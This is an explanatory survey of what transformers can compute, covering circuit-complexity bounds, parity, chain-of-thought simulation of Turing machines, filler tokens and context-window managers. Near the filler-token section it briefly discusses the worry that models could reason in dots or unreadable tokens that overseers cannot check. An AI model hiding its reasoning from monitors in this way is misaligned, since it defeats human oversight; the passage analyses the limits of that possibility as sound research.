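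This holds even if the transformer calculates with fractions of unlimited length. Suppose the alphabet has two symbols and the input has 1,000 positions. Then at most 2,000 vectors are possible before the first layer, one for each symbol at each position. With one head, the new vector at a position depends on its old vector and one other, so at most $2000^2$, or 4 million, are possible after one layer, and 16 trillion after two. For a fixed number of layers, the total is polynomial in the input length $n$. The circuit can therefore refer to each vector by a label of $O(\log n)$ bits and ignore its digits.

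With a constant number of bits per number, softmax cannot average precisely enough to count. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to rounding. The paper studies floating-point numbers added in increasing order, so that the order of the tokens cannot affect the sum. For every number format there is then some $k$ such that copies of a value beyond the $k$th leave the sum unchanged. With three significant decimal digits, for instance, a running total of 1s stops at 1,000, because 1,001 rounds back to 1,000. A circuit can detect "at least $k$ ones" for a fixed $k$ without majority gates, using one AND gate for every group of $k$ positions and an OR gate over all the groups.

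With limited precision, the transformers that Ahvonen and colleagues describe, which have no positional encodings, can decide whether a text contains exactly five a's but not whether it contains more a's than b's. With unlimited precision, roughly the reverse is true, because attention without positions then returns exact proportions, and five a's among ten tokens give the same proportion as fifty among a hundred.

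Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the bounds for a fixed number of layers. In *average hard attention*, a head averages over all positions tied for the highest score.

| Attention | Bits per number | Upper bound | Is the bound tight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Unlimited (rational numbers) | AC0 | No |
| Softmax or average hard | Constant | AC0 | Yes, if vectors may grow polynomially with the input |
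| Softmax or average hard | Order of $\log n$ | TC0 | Yes, if vectors may grow polynomially with the input |

The bounds apply to encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. They also apply to decoders, because the mask only removes terms from the sums.

Pablo Barceló and colleagues found AC0 problems that no transformer with unique hard attention solves. These transformers do solve every problem expressible in first-order logic over positions, with formulas that may also test any property of a single position, such as "every even position holds a 1". The other two bounds are tight because Zhiyuan Li and colleagues constructed transformers that reach all of AC0 and all of TC0, but their vectors lengthen with the input. A vector that long can hold the whole input, and the layers can then evaluate a circuit on it. Real models have vectors of fixed length, so AC0 and TC0 are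 only upper limits for them, and they may fall well short.

### Parity by counting

Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the early 1980s that AC0 does not contain parity. Transformers with unique hard attention compute only functions in AC0, as do those with softmax attention at constant precision, so neither can compute parity at every length. An attention head that averages accurately can reduce parity to counting the 1s in the input.

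Take the string 110100. If all the scores are equal, each token receives the weight $1/6$, and if the value at each position is the bit itself, the head returns

$$\frac{1+1+0+1+0+0}{6}=0.5 .$$

Multiplying by the length gives $0.5\times 6=3$ ones, and 3 is odd.

The same uniform head works at any length, but the last step, from "3" to "odd", needs a larger network as inputs grow. As the count goes from 0 to $n$, the answer changes $n$ times. With the count as input, a feed-forward network with one hidden layer has a graph made of straight segments, with at most one bend per hidden unit. Each segment can cross the threshold between "even" and "odd" only once, so the network needs at least $n$ segments, and so at least $n-1$ hidden units. That is 5 units for this string and 999,999 for a million tokens. A TC0 circuit grows similarly, since it needs an "at least $k$" gate for each $k$ and then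 checks whether, for some odd $k$, the input has at least $k$ ones but not $k+1$.

More layers can replace the extra units. A network can replace a count $c$ between 0 and 8 with $|c-4|$, which halves the range and preserves parity because 4 is even. It then takes the result's distance from 2, and that number's distance from 1, which gives 1 for an even count and 0 for an odd one. For example, a count of 3 becomes 1, then 1, then 0. Each step takes only two ReLU units, but the number of steps grows like $\log_2 n$, reaching 20 for a million tokens.

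Attention can also do the last step with a network of fixed size, if the positional encoding supplies two things at each position $i$: the fraction $i/n$ and a mark for odd or even. The average 0.5 then equals the fraction at position 3, and no multiplication by 6 is necessary. A head in the next layer can give position $i$ the score

$$2\times 0.5\times\frac{i}{6}-\left(\frac{i}{6}\right)^2,$$

which is highest at $i=3$, and copy the mark "odd" from there. (A start token at position 0 handles strings with no 1s.) But position 3 leads its neighbours by only $1/36$, and in general the lead is $1/n^2$. Hard attention can act on any lead, whereas softmax needs scores multiplied by a factor that grows like $n^2$ to stay equally focused. With fixed weights the head blurs as the input lengthens, in keeping with the dilution bound of Qiao and colleagues. The encoding also has to contain $n$, which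 a decoder reading a text from left to right does not have in advance.

Parity lies in TC0, and a transformer can represent it at any given length, but each construction needs more units, more layers or larger weights as the input grows. These constructions do not establish whether training finds any of the solutions.

### Permutations and formulas

Counting is not known to be enough to compute the product of a long list of permutations of five objects. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that any problem in NC1 can be turned into a question about such a product, with a list of polynomial length. NC1 is the class of problems solved by polynomial-size circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. It contains TC0 and lies within logarithmic space. A TC0 solution to the five-object task would therefore give TC0 solutions to every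 problem in NC1. With four or fewer objects, the task is in TC0.

Evaluating Boolean formulas is equally hard, as Samuel Buss proved in 1987. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, treat it as a special case of answering questions built from smaller questions. One example is "Which US state's highest mountain has the lowest elevation?" A model can find each state's highest mountain in parallel, but can compare their elevations only afterward. The sub-questions form a tree, and Yehudai and colleagues prove that no constant-depth transformer with log precision can answer all such questions unless TC0 equals NC1.

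They also show that one layer for each level of the tree is enough. In ((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0)), one layer evaluates both inner brackets and the next evaluates the OR. Each token attends to the tokens for its sub-questions, and all the layers can use the same weights. The construction depends on a positional encoding that gives every token an identifier, its parent's identifier and its depth in the tree. A model that reads a formula as plain text must work out this structure from the brackets.

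### What the impossibility claims rest on

The claim that constant-depth transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas assumes that TC0 differs from NC1, which nobody has proved. If the two were equal, constant-depth circuits with majority gates could evaluate any Boolean formula, and the construction by Li and colleagues would turn those circuits into constant-depth transformers, although with vectors that grow with the input.

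The corresponding claim about graphs needs a weaker assumption. *Let Me Think!* (2025) relies on the common conjecture that TC0 circuits cannot decide whether a path connects two nodes of an undirected graph. That problem is complete for logarithmic space, so the conjecture is equivalent to TC0 not containing all of logarithmic space. The conjecture follows if TC0 differs from NC1, but it could hold even if the two were equal.

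Yehudai and colleagues cite an unconditional proof by Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu that decoders with $L$ layers are strictly weaker than decoders with $L+1$ layers at composing functions. The mask matters here because it stops early positions from using later tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that lower bounds for encoders would imply lower bounds for a class of constant-depth circuits that current techniques cannot handle, which would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

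AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not whether TC0 equals polynomial time, which Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open in August. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue from early October, has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their headings mentions a separation of TC0 from a larger class. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about circuits that only add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not imply the corresponding statement for Boolean circuits, which the transformer bounds use.

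A widely used hardness assumption can also turn out to be false. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that those results may still be true but have lost their support. The hypothesis concerned running time, not circuits of fixed depth, so its refutation is not direct evidence about TC0, but it is a good reason to state any assumption a claim depends on.

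### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the length

Even if a fixed number of layers is too few for these tasks, the number needed for the permutation task grows slowly with the number of moves. The moves must stay in order, but they can be grouped in any way, so a network can combine neighbouring pairs in each round. Eight moves become four, then two, then one. A thousand moves take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

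The trick works for every regular language, meaning every property of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading the string once. Each symbol acts as a function from states to states, and these functions combine in pairs as permutations do. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that transformers can recognise all regular languages and decide graph connectivity if they repeat layers so that their depth grows logarithmically with the context length.

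They then conclude that a transformer with a fixed depth $d$ can solve these problems for inputs up to a length of $2^{O(d)}$. If each doubling of the length took two layers, 32 layers would handle 65,536 tokens and 64 layers about 4 billion. A proof that no fixed depth works at every length may therefore have little relevance to a deep model at the lengths people actually use.

Adding width is a much less efficient way to solve problems outside TC0. A fixed-depth transformer whose vectors grow polynomially with input length can still compute only functions in TC0, so its width would have to grow faster than any polynomial. With chain of thought, the number of steps would have to grow faster than the logarithm of the input length.

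Transformers of logarithmic depth cannot solve the hardest polynomial-time problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit given as input, unless NC equals polynomial time, which most researchers doubt. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth bounded by a fixed power of $\log n$. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even a depth equal to a higher power of $\log n$ would not be enough.

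## How chain of thought lets a transformer simulate any program

Chain of thought lets a model do more sequential computation than its fixed number of layers allows in one forward pass, because each token it writes carries a result from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. In a 32-layer model, 32 more layers can then work on that result, so a chain of 1,000 tokens allows up to 32,000 layers of computation in sequence. But only the token itself passes from the last layer back to the first, which is at most about 17 bits per step with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

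For parity, 17 bits are more than enough. Given 110100, a model can write the parity of the first symbol, then of the first two, and so on: 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 1 stands for odd. Each new token depends only on the previous parity and the next input symbol.

### Recording moves instead of storing the tape

A Turing machine also overwrites its tape, whereas a transformer can only append tokens. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, solved this problem by recording what the machine does at each step instead of storing the tape. Their transformer uses attention over this record to determine which symbol is now under the head.

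The lecture notes by Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), *Transformers and Turing Machines*, set out the procedure clearly. Each token that the transformer writes stands for one step of the machine and contains the symbol written, the direction of the move and the new state. To produce the next token, the transformer does four things:

1. It adds up all past moves, which gives the cell where the head now stands.
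2. It finds the most recent earlier step at which the head stood on that cell.
3. It takes the symbol written at that step, or the original input symbol if the head has never been there.
4. It applies the machine's rule for the current state and this symbol, and writes the resulting action as the next token.

If the machine halts, the transformer writes "accept" or "reject". If the machine runs forever, so does the chain.

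### A complete run

Take a machine that adds 1 twice to the binary number 011, which is 3. The digits occupy cells 1 to 3, and the head starts on the rightmost, cell 3. Adding 1 in binary means turning 1s into 0s from the right until a 0 turns up, and then turning that 0 into a 1. The machine has these rules:

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first addition | 1 | 0 | left | first addition |
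| first addition | 0 | 1 | right | return |
| return | 0 | 0 | right | second addition |
| second addition | 1 | 0 | left | second addition |
| second addition | 0 | 1 | right | halt |

The state "return" moves the head back exactly two cells, which is right for this input. A machine for numbers of any length would continue to the first blank cell and then step back.

The transformer receives the tokens 0, 1, 1 and a start marker, then writes one token per step. The last column of the next table shows what each written token contains.

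| Step | Head on cell | Last earlier visit | Symbol read | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | none | 1 (input) | write 0, left, first addition |
| 2 | 2 | none | 1 (input) | write 0, left, first addition |
| 3 | 1 | none | 0 (input) | write 1, right, return |
| 4 | 2 | step 2 | 0 | write 0, right, second addition |
| 5 | 3 | step 1 | 0 | write 1, right, halt |

The most recent writes to cells 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and 1, so the result is 101, or 5.

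At step 5 the context still contains the original 1 for cell 3, which is never removed, but the correct symbol is the 0 from step 1. If attention fetched the original 1 instead, the machine would write 0 in cell 3, move left, turn the 0 in cell 2 into a 1 and halt with 110, which is 6.

### How attention finds the right symbol

To add up the moves, an attention head gives equal weight to every token so far. At step 5 there are eight tokens: three input symbols, the start marker and four actions. Each input symbol counts as one move to the right, so the tape head is at cell 3 before the machine starts. The moves are then $+1,+1,+1,0,-1,-1,+1,+1$. Their sum is 3, but the attention head returns their average, $3/8$.

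Chiang and colleagues use a positional encoding that contains $1/(i+1)$, $1$, $i$ and $i^2$ for position $i$, counting from 0. The fraction $1/8$ is therefore available too, and a second head can give each position $j$ the score

$$2\cdot\tfrac{3}{8}\,j-\tfrac{1}{8}\,j^2 ,$$

which is highest at $j=3$. This is the same kind of curve that turned an average into a count in the parity construction.

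The next head has to find the latest visit to cell 3. Let $h$ be the current cell, $c_k$ the cell visited at step $k$, $j_k$ the position of that step's token, and $T$ the number of tokens so far. Earlier layers have already computed $c_k$ at each of these tokens. The score for step $k$ is

$$2hc_k-c_k^2+\frac{j_k}{2T}.$$

The first two terms sum to $h^2-(h-c_k)^2$, which is highest when $c_k=h$. Cell numbers are integers, so a visit to any other cell scores at least 1 less on these terms. The last term is always below one half, so it cannot make up that difference, but it favours the later of two visits to the same cell.

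At step 5, with $h=3$ and $T=8$, the scores of steps 1 to 4 are 9.25, 8.31, 5.38 and 8.44. Hard attention picks step 1 and copies its 0. If the head were on cell 2 instead, steps 2 and 4 would score 4.31 and 4.44, and attention would correctly pick step 4, the later write. A feed-forward layer then checks whether the fetched visit was to the current cell. If it was not, the layer uses the input symbol, which comes from another lookup by position. Applying the rule is easy because a machine has only finitely many combinations of state and symbol, five in this example.

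### From the first proof to a language model

The construction of Pérez and colleagues is small, with one encoder layer, three decoder layers and vectors of $2|Q|+4|\Sigma|+11$ numbers, where $|Q|$ is the number of states and $|\Sigma|$ the number of symbols. The adding machine has four states, including "halt", and three symbols (0, 1 and the blank), so its vectors have 31 numbers.

Its assumptions are further from practice. The network calculates with exact fractions of any length, uses hard attention, and has a decoder that passes whole vectors from one step to the next instead of tokens from a vocabulary. With a fixed number of digits, there are only finitely many positional encodings, so they only enlarge the alphabet. The network's output then depends only on the proportion of each symbol, and it cannot tell whether the number of a's is even. Pérez and colleagues conclude that their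 transformer is not Turing-complete at fixed precision.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) extends the proof to a transformer closer to a language model. This transformer is decoder-only, writes ordinary tokens, includes layer normalisation and needs no positional encoding. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard length, so the network cannot simply keep large numbers such as $i^2$. Merrill and Sabharwal use this rescaling to build what they call the *layer-norm hash*.

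The average of the moves has a different denominator at every token, so in the run above cell 3 appears as $3/4$ at step 1 but as $3/8$ at step 5. A head that attends evenly to all tokens and has the value 1 only at the start marker outputs $1/4$ and $1/8$ at those steps. The pairs $(3/4,1/4)$ and $(3/8,1/8)$ point in the same direction, so they become identical when scaled to unit length, and their dot product is exactly 1. The scaled pair for cell 2 has a dot product of 0.990 with the pair for cell 3. Hard attention can therefore test whether two steps visited the same cell.

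The differences soon become tiny. For cells 1,000 and 1,001 the dot product falls short of 1 by about $5\times10^{-13}$, which is one reason the number of digits must grow with the length of the run. The construction also assumes attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions, a mask that stops a token from attending to itself, and a normalisation step that can pick out part of a vector. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a more recent proof by Jiang and colleagues that works with softmax.

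### Power by number of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, plus the output tokens. The length of the chain thus corresponds to the running time of an ordinary program. The next table gives the results for transformers with a fixed number of layers and log precision, where length now means the combined length of the input and chain.

| Tokens before the answer, for input length $n$ | What the transformer can compute |
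|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Order of $\log n$ | Only problems in TC0 |
| Order of $n$ | At least everything a Turing machine computes in order of $n$ steps, including all regular languages; nothing that takes much more than $n^2$ steps |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in polynomial time |
| No limit | Everything that any Turing machine computes |

Merrill and Sabharwal had shown only that a transformer with a chain of logarithmic length stays within logarithmic space. Li and colleagues lowered the limit to TC0 by having a circuit try all possible chains at once. If each token is 0 or 1 and the input has 1,024 symbols, a chain of 20 tokens can take $2^{20}=1024^2$ forms, or about a million. For each form, the circuit contains a copy of the transformer's computation, which checks whether every token is the one the transformer would have written after the tokens before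 it. The copies run in parallel. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. The circuit's depth stays fixed and its size stays polynomial as the input grows. A chain of 1,024 tokens would require $2^{1024}$ copies, so the argument no longer works. Li and colleagues prove the TC0 limit for transformers that use fixed-point numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal did not find a concrete problem that a logarithmic chain would help solve.

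The upper limit for polynomial chains follows from counting operations. Each forward pass compares the new token with all earlier ones, so $n$ input tokens and $t$ chain tokens require on the order of $(n+t)^2$ comparisons. If $t$ is polynomial in $n$, a Turing machine can do the whole calculation in polynomial time.

The claim that chains add power at logarithmic precision depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 is smaller than the larger classes. No such assumption is needed when each number has a constant number of bits. Li and colleagues prove that a constant-precision transformer stays inside AC0, which does not contain parity, if it has no chain or a chain of logarithmic length. With a chain of linear length, and vectors that lengthen with $\log n$ so that positions remain distinct, it can recognise every regular language, including parity.

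Their construction simulates a circuit instead of a Turing machine, writing one token for each gate. For the circuit (NOT $x_1$) AND $x_2$ and the input 0, 1, the chain is 1, 1, where the first token is the value of the NOT gate and the second is the value of the AND gate. The positional encoding stores the type of the next gate and the positions of its two inputs. Each input length has a different circuit, so it needs its own model. With chains of polynomial length, such families of models solve every problem that polynomial-size circuits solve, even if no algorithm generates the circuits. They can therefore solve some problems that no polynomial-time algorithm solves, but only because the designer can build different information into the model for each input length.

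Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to compose permutations of five objects. One group learned to give only the answer, and a second learned to write out the partial results first. A third learned to predict the same partial results at the input positions but did not receive them as input, which tested whether a chain helps only by providing more training labels. Only the networks that wrote a chain did well. The others were mostly about 20% accurate, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

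The theorems do not guarantee such success, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limits the theorems place on what a transformer can compute also limit what it can learn.

### How short a chain can be

Long chains are slow and expensive to generate, so developers try to shorten them. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some tasks there is a limit to how short they can be. The theorems apply to transformers with unique hard attention whose numbers of layers and heads do not grow with the input. The vectors may grow longer with the input, and the positional encoding can be arbitrary.

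Parity depends on every symbol and each head looks at only one position, but these facts alone don't show that the model needs many steps to compute parity. AND also depends on every symbol, yet a single head computes it without a chain of thought by attending to a 0 if there is one. This works because the position the head selects depends on the whole input.

Amiri and colleagues therefore limit how much of the input the heads can read. They prove that fixing a small share of the input symbols, such as 1%, can make each vector in the network depend on at most a constant number of the remaining symbols. Each token of the chain then also depends on a limited number of symbols, and fixing those symbols fixes the token. Suppose that 100 symbols are enough to fix one token. Fixing 5,000 symbols is then enough for a chain of 50 tokens. In an input of 100,000, most symbols are still free, but the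 chain and the answer no longer depend on them. The parity of the input always depends on the free symbols, since changing even one of them reverses it. A chain for parity must therefore grow in proportion to the input.

The same method gives bounds for other tasks, and Amiri and colleagues found chains that nearly reach them. The table omits constant factors.

| Task | Chain must be at least | A chain that works |
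|---|---|---|
| Parity of $N$ bits | $N$ | $N$, the running parities |
| Product of two $N$-bit numbers | $N$, even for the middle bit alone | $N\log N$, by a Fourier transform |
| Median of $N$ numbers | $N$ | $N$, listing the lower half in order |
| Whether a path connects two nodes of a directed graph with $V$ nodes and $E$ connections | $E\log V$ | $E\log V$, by a breadth-first search |

The usual school method for multiplication would take about $N^2$ steps. Addition needs no chain in this model, which may help explain why transformers learn it more easily than multiplication. A regular language either lies in AC0 and needs no chain, or requires a chain that grows at least linearly.

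Amiri and colleagues tested transformers on parity with up to 500 bits, letting them write only every second running parity, every third, and so on. The models succeeded when they wrote at least about one in three parities and failed when they wrote fewer. On graphs with 5 to 35 nodes, a model with a full chain of thought was perfect, while one without a chain performed at chance on all but very small graphs.

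The theorem does not apply to an averaging head, which can count the 1s in a single pass. Amiri and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds hold only for unique hard attention and only for the worst input of each length. They argue that the bounds still matter in practice because a function that changes with every input symbol requires very finely tuned weights, which training rarely finds for long inputs. They leave open whether another kind of attention allows chains that are both short and learnable.

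### The prompt as the program

In the simulations so far, the feed-forward weights contain one machine's rules, and the vocabulary contains tokens for its states. Each program therefore needs its own transformer, whereas people use a single language model for many tasks by changing the prompt.

The transformer in *Ask, and it shall be given* works in this second way. Its weights and its vocabulary of 23 tokens never change. The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes, A and B, whose cells hold 0 or 1. An instruction can move one tape's head by one cell, write a 0 or 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain value, or halt. A fixed vocabulary cannot include a separate number for every line of every possible program, so the distance of a jump is written as repeated symbols, such as three plus signs for three instructions forward.

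The chain of thought logs each instruction as the transformer executes it. The log repeats the distance after a jump that takes effect and has a slash after a jump whose condition fails. Attention recovers the current place in the program from this log by adding one for each ordinary instruction and the distance for each jump, much as it recovers the position of the head.

The input is also encoded as such a log, as though the machine had just written it on tape A. The two-bit input 01 becomes 24 tokens. Eleven of them move the head and write the bits, and the other thirteen form a jump back to the first instruction. Without this jump, the transformer would start eleven lines too far into the program.

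A transformer can simulate any program with a chain of thought not much longer than the computation itself. A computation of $t$ steps on a two-tape Turing machine needs a chain of length of order $t$, and one on a machine with any number of tapes needs at most order $t\log t$. For a million steps, the $\log t$ factor is about 20.

The proof also excludes some trivial ways of meeting the definition. A transformer of finite size cannot have memorised infinitely many functions, and a finite prompt cannot list the answers to infinitely many inputs. The software that converts the input into tokens cannot do the computation in advance either, because it may take at most time proportional to the input's length. But the researchers designed the weights, so the proof does not show that a trained language model will execute any program in its prompt without errors.

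### Iteration heads

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) looked inside small trained transformers to see whether they use anything like these mechanisms. They studied tasks in which each input symbol updates a state, $s_t=F(s_{t-1},x_t)$. For parity, $F$ adds the new bit to the state and takes the remainder after division by 2. The model reads the input $x_1,\dots,x_L$ and an end-of-input marker, then writes $s_1, s_2,\dots,s_L$.

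To write $s_t$, the model has to fetch the $t$th input symbol, which two layers can do. For example, if the input has 29 symbols, the marker is at position 30. When the model is at position 34, the head in the first layer attends to the marker and obtains its position, and the feed-forward part computes $34-30+1=5$. The head in the second layer then attends to position 5 and fetches $x_5$. The current token is $s_4$, so the last feed-forward part, which is the only part that depends on the task, can compute $s_5$ from $s_4$ and $x_5$. Cabannes and colleagues, who worked out this construction, named the pair of attention patterns an *iteration head*.

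They then trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on inputs of up to 32 symbols. The trained attention patterns matched the design. Almost all the attention weight in the first layer went to the marker, and in the second layer it moved along the input one symbol at a time. Removing either pattern reduced accuracy almost to chance, while removing all the other attention did not reduce it.

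The heads also transferred between tasks. A network trained to copy its input reached 100% accuracy on parity after fewer than 20 more epochs (passes through the training data), in which only its last feed-forward part changed. Learning parity from scratch took about 1,000 epochs. A network that first trained for 200 epochs on a different task, computing $sx+1$ modulo 11 at each step, learned parity in fewer than 300 epochs in total. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that parity is hard to learn alone because it has many possible solutions, which pull the weights in different directions. The order of the symbols matters in the other task, which rules out many such solutions. Earlier training can thus act as an inductive bias for later tasks.

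But training did not always produce an iteration head. When the vectors were small, subtracting positions became difficult, and some networks attended only to every second position, where the first layer had already combined two neighbouring symbols. One-layer networks also learned to write correct chains for parity by some other method. In one setting with small vectors and inputs of up to 32 bits, networks that answered directly did better than those that wrote a chain, because adding up 32 bits was easier than subtracting positions.

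An iteration head is much simpler than simulating a Turing machine. It reads the input once, from left to right, and never has to find the latest of several writes to the same cell. The experiments are good evidence that training can find a mechanism that keeps its state in written tokens and fetches the rest by attention, but they tested only lengths that occurred in training.

### What meaningless tokens can add

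A written chain of thought gives a model more forward passes and new information to read in each one. To separate the two effects, researchers replace the chain with *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots. The dots are the same whatever the model computed, so they carry no results from the last layer back to the first, and the number of sequential computation steps does not grow. But each dot adds a position with its own vector, which every layer can use for extra computation.

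Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain why a polynomial number of dots cannot take a transformer beyond TC0. The lengthened input is still polynomial in the original length, so a fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size can simulate the transformer. Dots can help with problems within TC0, though. Pfau and colleagues used a task in which the model sees a list of digit pairs, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and decides whether any three add up to 00 when each digit is added modulo 10. In this list, 10, 73 and 27 do.

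Four items form six pairs. With six dots, each dot can add one pair in one layer and, in the next layer, look for a third item that cancels the sum. The answer token then checks whether any dot found one. Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on such lists. It reached 100% accuracy with dots and did poorly without them, although the version without dots trained for five times as many steps.

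Learning to use the dots was difficult. Models succeeded when their training data also included written chains that listed the sums of all the pairs, a calculation that splits into independent parts. Chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach them to use the dots. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler tokens.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites experiments by Greenblatt in which newer, larger models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, benefited from filler without being trained to use it. On questions that require three facts in a row, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. In the paper's own tests, the benefit grew with the amount of filler, leveled off, and declined when the filler was very long.

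*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers of fixed depth with averaging hard attention and a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves the same for AC0 when each number has a constant number of bits, and shows that such transformers cannot solve every problem in AC0 without the extra tokens. Both classes grow if the depth also grows. According to *Looped Transformers* (2026), padding expands the workspace while repeated layers add sequential depth.

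Parity shows how much the content of the tokens can matter. A transformer with unique hard attention can compute the parity of $N$ bits in $N$ tokens by writing out the running parities. Amiri and colleagues prove that if it writes dots instead, the number of dots must grow faster than any polynomial in $N$. In their experiments, dots helped far less than written parities, even when there were many more dots than input bits.

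Pfau and colleagues worry that models could use filler tokens for reasoning that nobody can check by reading the text. According to the theorems, this is possible only for work that the model can do in parallel. A computation that needs more successive rounds than the model has layers must pass through tokens whose content depends on earlier results, but the proofs don't require those tokens to make sense to a human reader.

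## Precision, context windows and memory in deployed systems

A chain of thought that records a million steps of a Turing machine is about a million tokens long, and the model must be able to attend to all of it. A deployed model has a fixed *context window*, the largest number of tokens it can read in one forward pass. Cui and colleagues object to the usual proofs of Turing-completeness, and to support their objection they classified 14 works that simulate Turing machines or claim universality. All 14 let the window grow with the input, the run or the memory that the computation needs, and only two keep the number of digits of precision constant. Such a proof describes a *scaling family*, in which longer inputs get a larger model, but a user has one *fixed system* for inputs of every length.

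### Model, decoding rule and context manager

When a text no longer fits into the window, some software has to decide which tokens the model reads next. Cui and colleagues call this software the *context manager* and describe a deployed system as a triple $(T,D,C)$. $T$ is the transformer, with its weights, its window of $N$ tokens and its number format. $D$ is the decoding rule, which picks a token from the probabilities that $T$ computes. $C$ is the context manager. It stores a string $r$ of any length, which at the start is the user's input. Each step then runs

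$$w_t=C_w(r_t),\qquad \hat x_{t+1}=D(T(w_t)),\qquad r_{t+1}=C_r(\hat x_{t+1},r_t).$$

The manager selects a window $w_t$ from the stored string, the model and the decoding rule produce one token, and the manager uses that token to update the string.

A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows only $V^N$ possible windows of length $N$, so the transformer and its decoding rule are equivalent to a lookup table with one row per window, however complex the attention. Only the stored string can grow with the problem, so the system's computational power depends on what the manager keeps there and how the model can access it.

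A context manager that could run any algorithm would make the model irrelevant, so Cui and colleagues analyse simple managers. These keep strings in structures such as queues, take a few tokens from the front, add a few at the end and call the model.

### Keeping only a summary

The simplest context manager drops the oldest tokens once the window is full, so the latest $N$ tokens are the system's whole memory. If decoding is deterministic and the system writes more than $V^N$ tokens, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, some window must occur twice, and from then on the output repeats forever.

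Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI instead offer a command that replaces earlier conversation with a shorter summary. In the version Cui and colleagues analyse, the manager fills the window from the front of the stored string. If the whole string fits, the model continues it as usual. If not, the manager adds an instruction to summarise, and the summary replaces the text it covers. The next window contains the summary and the next part of the input.

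A Turing machine can simulate this system in constant space. It reads the input once from left to right, using $N$ cells for the current window and a fixed workspace for one forward pass. After it has passed a token, only the window can hold information about that token. The window has finitely many possible contents, so the system is equivalent to a finite automaton and recognises only regular languages. Random sampling does not change this, because nondeterministic constant-space machines also recognise only regular languages.

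Such a system cannot check whether two strings of arbitrary length on either side of a marker # are equal. There are $2^m$ strings of $m$ bits. Once $2^m$ exceeds the number of possible window contents, two different strings $x$ and $y$ must leave the window with the same contents after the system reads the #. From then on it treats $x\#x$ and $y\#x$ alike, so it gives a wrong answer on one of them. Similar arguments show that it cannot recognise palindromes or check sums of arbitrarily long binary numbers.

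At just under 17 bits per token, a window of a million tokens can hold about 2 megabytes, but a summary of 4,000 tokens can hold only about 8 kilobytes. Everything that later steps use from the earlier text must fit into that summary. An assistant that summarises one 10-kilobyte file before opening another therefore cannot be guaranteed to notice every difference between them. An assistant that can reopen the first file avoids this problem, but the disk then serves as external memory and the theorem no longer applies.

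### A queue that holds the whole problem

In what Cui and colleagues call *appending-style* management, the manager passes the first $N$ tokens of the stored string to the model, appends the model's new token to the end of the string, and deletes the first token. The string therefore always has the same length as the input. A Turing machine with tape length proportional to the input length can store the string and imitate every step, so the system can compute no more than such a *linear-space* machine.

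It can also do no less. The proof relies on a construction by Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, which uses a window of only two tokens. The string circulates like a ring, and a mark on one token shows where the Turing machine's head stands. The model reads two tokens and writes a new copy of the first one. To move the mark to the left, it adds the mark if the second token has it and otherwise leaves the copy unmarked. Starting from a b c\* d, three steps are enough:

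| Tokens read | Token written | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| a b | a | b c\* d a |
| b c\* | b\* | c\* d a b\* |
| c\* d | c | d a b\* c |

The mark has moved from c to b. Moving it to the right is much harder, because the model must write a marked copy of d while it reads d and a, and it cannot tell from those two tokens that the mark was on c. Schuurmans and colleagues leave one mark at c and send others leftwards around the ring at different speeds until one of them stops on d. For a string of length $n$, this takes on the order of $n^3$ steps. With 1,000 tokens, simulating a left move takes 2,000 steps and simulating a right move takes about 998 million, so the construction is of purely theoretical interest.

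Cui and colleagues complete the argument by showing how to build a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that carries out any given rule for turning two tokens into one. Every linear-space machine therefore has a fixed system with a two-token window that simulates it, and one of these systems checks whether two strings are equal.

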